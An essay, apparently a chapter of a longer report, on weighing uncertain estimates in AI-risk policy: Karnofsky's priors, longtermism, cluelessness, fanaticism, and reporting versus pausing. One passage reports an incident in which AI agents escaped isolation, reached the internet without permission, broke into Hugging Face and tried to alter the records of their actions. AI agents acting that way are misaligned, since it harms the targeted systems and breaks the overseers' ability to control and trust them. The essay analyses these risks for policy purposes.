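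This result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal prior. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that an action has a true value of 100 or more is less than one in 10^2,000. No realistic evidence could overcome that. A heavy-tailed prior gives much more probability to extreme values. The table compares the normal prior with a heavy-tailed one, a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation.

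| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted with the normal prior | Adjusted with the heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 96 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the third row, the heavy-tailed prior barely changes the estimate. Under that prior a true value near 100 is rare, but an error of ten standard deviations is far rarer, so the estimate is probably about right. In the last row, the evidence is so vague that the estimate counts for almost nothing under either prior. An even heavier tail could make the mugging work again. If outcomes ten times as large are less than ten times as rare, making a threat larger raises its expected value.

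Real data sometimes have heavy tails. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) discusses this for companies' experiments with product changes, where a heavy-tailed prior shrinks small effects towards zero but allows for a few very large ones. Technologies may be similar, since most inventions change little but a few, such as the steam engine, have had very large effects. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Toby Ord accepted the need for adjustment but thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for the mugging.

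The width of the prior matters as much as its shape. Another commenter, David Barry, started with an estimate that a certain kind of health charity saves a life for $100, and supposed that only the best 5% of such charities do as well. If cost-effectiveness varies 10,000-fold across the middle 95% of them, the typical cost is about $4,500 a life. If it varies only tenfold, the typical cost is $260. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can write down the right prior for such questions, so he prefers to look for several unrelated lines of evidence. Combining four independent estimates of 100, each with an error of 10, reduces the error to 5 and raises the adjusted value from about 1 to about 4. The AI Futures Project's six methods for forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive reduce the error much less than independent estimates would, because they share most of their data.

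Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to discount rough estimates, but not to ignore AI. He objected to a way of calculating, and his later argument about the most important century shows that he didn't rule out large effects.

### The case for longtermism

Many philosophers think the far future matters enormously even after a heavy discount. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall must also be near-best for the far future, meaning the time more than about a century from now.

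"The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts from the number of people who might live in the future. It puts the expected number at 10^24 or more, because humanity could last a very long time and settle other planets, and also tries much lower figures of 10^18 and 10^14. It then supposes that spending a billion dollars well on AI safety would lower the chance of a permanent catastrophe by one in 100,000. Each $100 would then lower it by one in a trillion, which is worth an expected trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the lower one and 100 on the lowest. Spending $100 on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives, so even on the lowest estimate AI safety would do 4,000 times as much good.

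Greaves and MacAskill look for outcomes that would last, because most effects of an action fade or get lost among other causes. Extinction is one such outcome, since it is permanent. A powerful AI system might also fix one set of values in place for as long as it survives, and the choice of those values could then matter for millions of years.

The least reliable number in this calculation is the one in 100,000, which is an assumption about how well the money would work. Karnofsky's adjustment applies strongly to it, because its error could easily be larger than the number itself. Some safety research may have raised the risk by making AI systems more useful, which sped up their development. If the effect could be negative, multiplying it by 10^24 makes both the expected benefit and the uncertainty vast.

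### Cluelessness

Greaves wrote about this difficulty in *Cluelessness* (2016). Every action has consequences that nobody can foresee. If you hold a door open for a stranger, they get home a few seconds earlier or later, which may change which children they have and everything those children do. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. You have no more reason to expect that holding the door will produce a tyrant than that letting it close will, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation.

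Complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when you have reasons to think an action's long-run effects are good, reasons to think they are bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Donating mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it also affects later population size, economic growth and perhaps political stability. Some of these effects may be good and others bad, and together they could easily outweigh the benefit of saving those lives.

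Greaves discusses using a range of probabilities to represent such doubt. Suppose a pause in AI development would make the long-run future either 10 units better or 10 units worse, and the evidence supports anything from a 30% to a 60% chance that it helps. Its expected value then lies anywhere from −4 to +2. Assuming a larger future widens that range, but the range still includes both negative and positive values. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a donor who can't tell which action helps could still pay for research into the question, or save the money until someone knows more. That is a fair answer for a donor with plenty of time, but it is less help to a government in 2026 that has to choose before the research is finished.

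### How quickly influence fades

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to measure how much the difficulty of predicting the future weakens the case for longtermism. He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. The first is public health in poor countries, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would end civilisation, and he deliberately assumes the money has only a two in 100 trillion (2 × 10^−14) chance of preventing one.

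Later events could cancel that difference. If the money prevents a catastrophe this century but another one destroys humanity 500 years later, the benefit lasts only 500 years. If the catastrophe does happen, a new civilisation could arise afterwards and cancel the loss. Tarsney assumes such events have a constant chance r each year, so the probability that the difference lasts t years is about e^(−rt).

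In his simplest model, humanity stays on Earth and its size and wellbeing remain level, at around six billion years of healthy life every year. The expected value of reducing the risk is then

(2 × 10^−14) × (6 × 10^9) / r = 0.00012 / r

For this to exceed 10,000, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one in 80 million a year, which seems very demanding. In the second model, humanity spreads through space at a constant speed, so the number of settled star systems grows with the cube of time. The expected value is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by 16. Spending on catastrophic risk is now the better option as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one in 7,400 a year.

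Tarsney's results are mixed because r is uncertain. Suppose that in the space-settling model you are 99.9% sure that r is one in 1,000. At that rate, spending the money on health does about 3,000 times more good than spending it on reducing catastrophic risk. But if you give the remaining 0.1% to a rate of one in 100,000, reducing catastrophic risk has 33 times the expected value of health spending, and nearly all of that value comes from the very unlikely case. (These probabilities are invented.) Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong for someone who maximises expected value however small the probabilities, but that on some reasonable views of the world it depends on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs.

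### Whether to accept tiny probabilities

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good is better than any certain, modest one. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), largely by showing that the alternatives have unpleasant consequences too. The obvious alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but nobody has found a good reason for any particular threshold. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested about one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about one in two quadrillion. The one-in-a-trillion chance that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to a $100 donation would be ignored under Buffon's threshold but not under Monton's.

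Thresholds also work badly for groups. Suppose 10,000 people each pay an equal share of a programme that lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Each share lowers the risk by one in a million, so under Buffon's rule everyone would ignore their own contribution, and the group would lose a programme well worth having.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. Suppose you are certain of one more year of good life, and someone offers to multiply the number of years by ten if you accept a 1% cut in your chance of getting them. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 2,000 trades, you have about a one in 540 million chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once. To avoid this outcome, you have to either refuse a trade that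 looks as good as those you accepted or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

Every position in this dispute has uncomfortable implications, and it seems unwise to let a large public decision depend on which one is right. A policy that makes sense only if a one in a trillion chance is given its full weight will not persuade people who reject fanaticism, and they may have good reasons for rejecting it.

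### Which objections reach the next two years

The effects of an action may fade over time, but this hardly matters for a claim about 2028. If later events had a 1% chance each year of cancelling those effects, 98% of the expected effect would remain after two years and less than 0.01% after a thousand.

Fanaticism isn't the issue either. Every member of the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and even a 5% chance would be an ordinary risk. The stakes can be large without counting future generations. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion living people, and a billion-dollar programme would remove a thousandth of that risk. It would save an expected 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The 1% and the thousandth are guesses, and the second deserves more suspicion, but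 neither is vanishingly small.

Karnofsky's adjustment does apply to short-range claims. Suppose that in October you expected AI to make Anthropic's progress 1.25 times as fast, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and you treat METR's factor of 2 as an estimate with an error of 0.4. The formula gives 1.4. If your earlier view had been twice as uncertain, it would give about 1.6. (The error sizes are invented, and this ignores METR's separate estimate of how much of the speed-up came from AI.) Two reasonable people can therefore read the same report and still reach different estimates. But next year's measurements will reduce the error, which should bring their estimates closer together.

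Thorstad's demand for evidence also applies, and company data could partly meet it within a few years. The record of earlier forecasters is less discouraging for two-year forecasts than for fifty-year ones.

Complex cluelessness applies even to the next two years, though more to how to respond than to what will happen. A government could be confident that AI research is speeding up and still not know whether slowing its own companies would make the world safer or give the lead to a less careful rival. Greaves co-wrote Chan and colleagues' September 2026 warning to governments. This is consistent with her earlier work, since feedback over a few years can show which reasons were better.

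### What later AI systems cannot do for us

If superintelligence may arrive soon, some preparations seem wasteful because AI could do them better later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is true of some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search far faster, and they expect nanotechnology to come late enough that only a few people need to study it now. They argue that a problem needs work today if it meets any of three conditions.

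- The problem arrives before AI is able to solve it. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if that group controlled it.
- The chance to act closes early. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and the first rules on a subject often last. The main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
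- Early work changes when people get help from advanced AI, what kind of help it is, or who gets it. Officials who can't legally use the best models on sensitive work won't benefit from good advice in a crisis.

Some opportunities disappear once people learn more. Before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China could each promise to give the other a fifth of the resulting resources if it wins. Most governments would value a guaranteed 20% far above a one in five chance of everything. If a government values resources at the square root of its percentage share, for instance, the guaranteed 20% is worth about 4.5 and the gamble is worth 2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The promise therefore has to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making it credible would be very difficult.

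The test is useful for setting priorities, but it requires people to predict the order in which problems and solutions will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that nobody can do this reliably, so they favour preparations that would help with many problems, such as better forecasting tools and more competent officials. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke has come under the kitchen door. They also think many of these preparations are cheap enough to be worth making even if no intelligence explosion happens.

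Some of their suggestions are risky. One is to start the intelligence explosion earlier by speeding up work on algorithms now, so that less improvement remains for later and the fastest period is less extreme. If that turned out to be a mistake, it couldn't be reversed, because researchers would already know the algorithms. An action that adds to the danger and can't be undone needs much stronger evidence than a plan to train civil servants.

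### The September 2026 warning

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its more than 20 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026) that they wrote in a personal capacity. It is unusual for senior people at competing laboratories to ask governments to prepare to constrain their own work, though their support doesn't make the argument correct.

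They warn of three dangers. Threats could develop faster than defences. For example, AI can speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make the vaccine and give it to each patient. People could also lose control of AI systems as they do and understand less of the research. And a state, company or faction with much better AI than everyone else could escape the checks that normally limit its power.

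Their evidence for the second danger includes an incident earlier in 2026. OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on security tests, supposedly isolated from one another. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. According to Stan, OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. The incident is good evidence that current safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because that would require AI systems to be good at research as well as hard to contain.

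Chan and colleagues don't give a probability for an intelligence explosion. They argue that it is possible and that the stakes are high enough to justify urgent preparation. This is a sound argument for measures that require little sacrifice, but it doesn't settle the case for those that require a lot. Their first priority is for governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies by requiring reports and perhaps having auditors work there. Their second is to develop ways to slow or steer the process. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, includes a speed limit on the growth of capabilities among the options. Their third is to prepare society, for example with emergency plans and better medical defences.

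They acknowledge that the second priority has drawbacks. A government could abuse a power to slow research by using it against every company except a favoured one, and delay would also postpone medical treatments. They mostly say that policymakers "should consider" such measures, and want them ready in case the evidence becomes stronger, because an intelligence explosion might move too fast for a legislature to start from nothing.

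### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think society will change much more slowly than the laboratories expect. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They sort views of AI by whether someone takes seriously its power to transform society, and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. They think too few people take both seriously.

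Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly and sceptics reply that clinical trials would still take years. They agree with the sceptics about the obstacle but think the discussion should go on to ask whether simulations could replace part of a trial, and whether regulators could work faster without approving dangerous drugs.

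They also want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI's risks. Training an AI system to behave well doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who uses a different one. A hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is safer no matter who wrote the attack, and would be safer even if AI progress stopped. Much of this work would therefore still be useful if forecasts of an intelligence explosion turned out to be wrong.

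Resilience is less convincing as a response to the fastest forecasts. Reforming a drug regulator or a court system could take a decade, but a superhuman AI researcher might exist in 2027. A society also can't recover from a permanent loss of control, because recovery requires that it still be able to act. Kapoor and colleagues include AI alignment in their portfolio of defences, so they don't rely on resilience alone, but their confidence in the portfolio depends partly on change being slow.

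Kapoor and colleagues think AI systems are improving much faster at tasks with answers that are easy to check than at open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. Chan and colleagues cite a system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop, where the standard is usually lower. Neither result settles how soon AI will automate research, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer systems. The two groups disagree about how quickly society might change, but both want much better measurements of AI's contribution to AI research. Because they support this for such different reasons, improving those measurements is a safer choice than a policy that depends on either group being right.

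### A cheap measure and a costly one

Required reporting is an example of a measure that places a light burden on companies, which would regularly give a government the figures that Chan and colleagues list and a breakdown of their research spending. A pause in training more capable models would place a heavy burden on them. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause in November 2026, until alignment and security are in a much better state. His reason was that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months.

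| | Required reporting | A pause in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time and some risk that secrets leak | Delayed medicines and other benefits, and heavy losses for companies |
| Reversibility | A government can repeal the rule but can't take back a leaked secret | A government can lift the pause but can't recover the lost time |
| Use if no explosion is coming | Shows that progress is slower than feared | Gives safety research more time, at a high price |
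| Use if one is coming | Gives earlier warning but no direct protection | Gives time to make systems safe, if rivals stop too |

Reporting is easy to justify at almost any probability worth discussing, but the pause is harder to justify. Suppose the pause would do 200 units of harm (C) and, if an uncontrolled explosion were otherwise on its way, 500 units of good (B). Since p × B must exceed C, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of such an explosion is above 40%. A government that puts the chance at 30% should not pause, because it would lose 50 units on average.

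Reporting can change that decision. Suppose reporting uses up 1 unit of value and correctly shows whether an explosion is coming 80% of the time. The government now pauses only when the reports point to an explosion. It gains 300 units in the 24% of cases where an explosion is coming and the reports show it, and loses 200 in the 14% where they give a false alarm. After subtracting the 1 unit for reporting, the average gain is 43 units. All these values are invented. Reporting offers little protection by itself, but it makes a pause worth having as an option.

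A RAND report, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, also recommends that the United States keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. This includes spending now on tools to verify future agreements. But some options expire, and a government that waits for better evidence may find that the intelligence explosion has already begun.

A conditional commitment is one way to avoid both mistakes. Like Sarma and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a signal beforehand, so that gradual change doesn't leave people arguing about whether anything has happened. Designing and running the tests would cost money, but the commitment need not slow AI development until the signal appears. A pause, however, would need inspectors, legal powers and ways to check that other countries had stopped. These could take years to build, so a government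 that might want to pause in 2028 has to start paying for them while it still doubts that it will ever pause.
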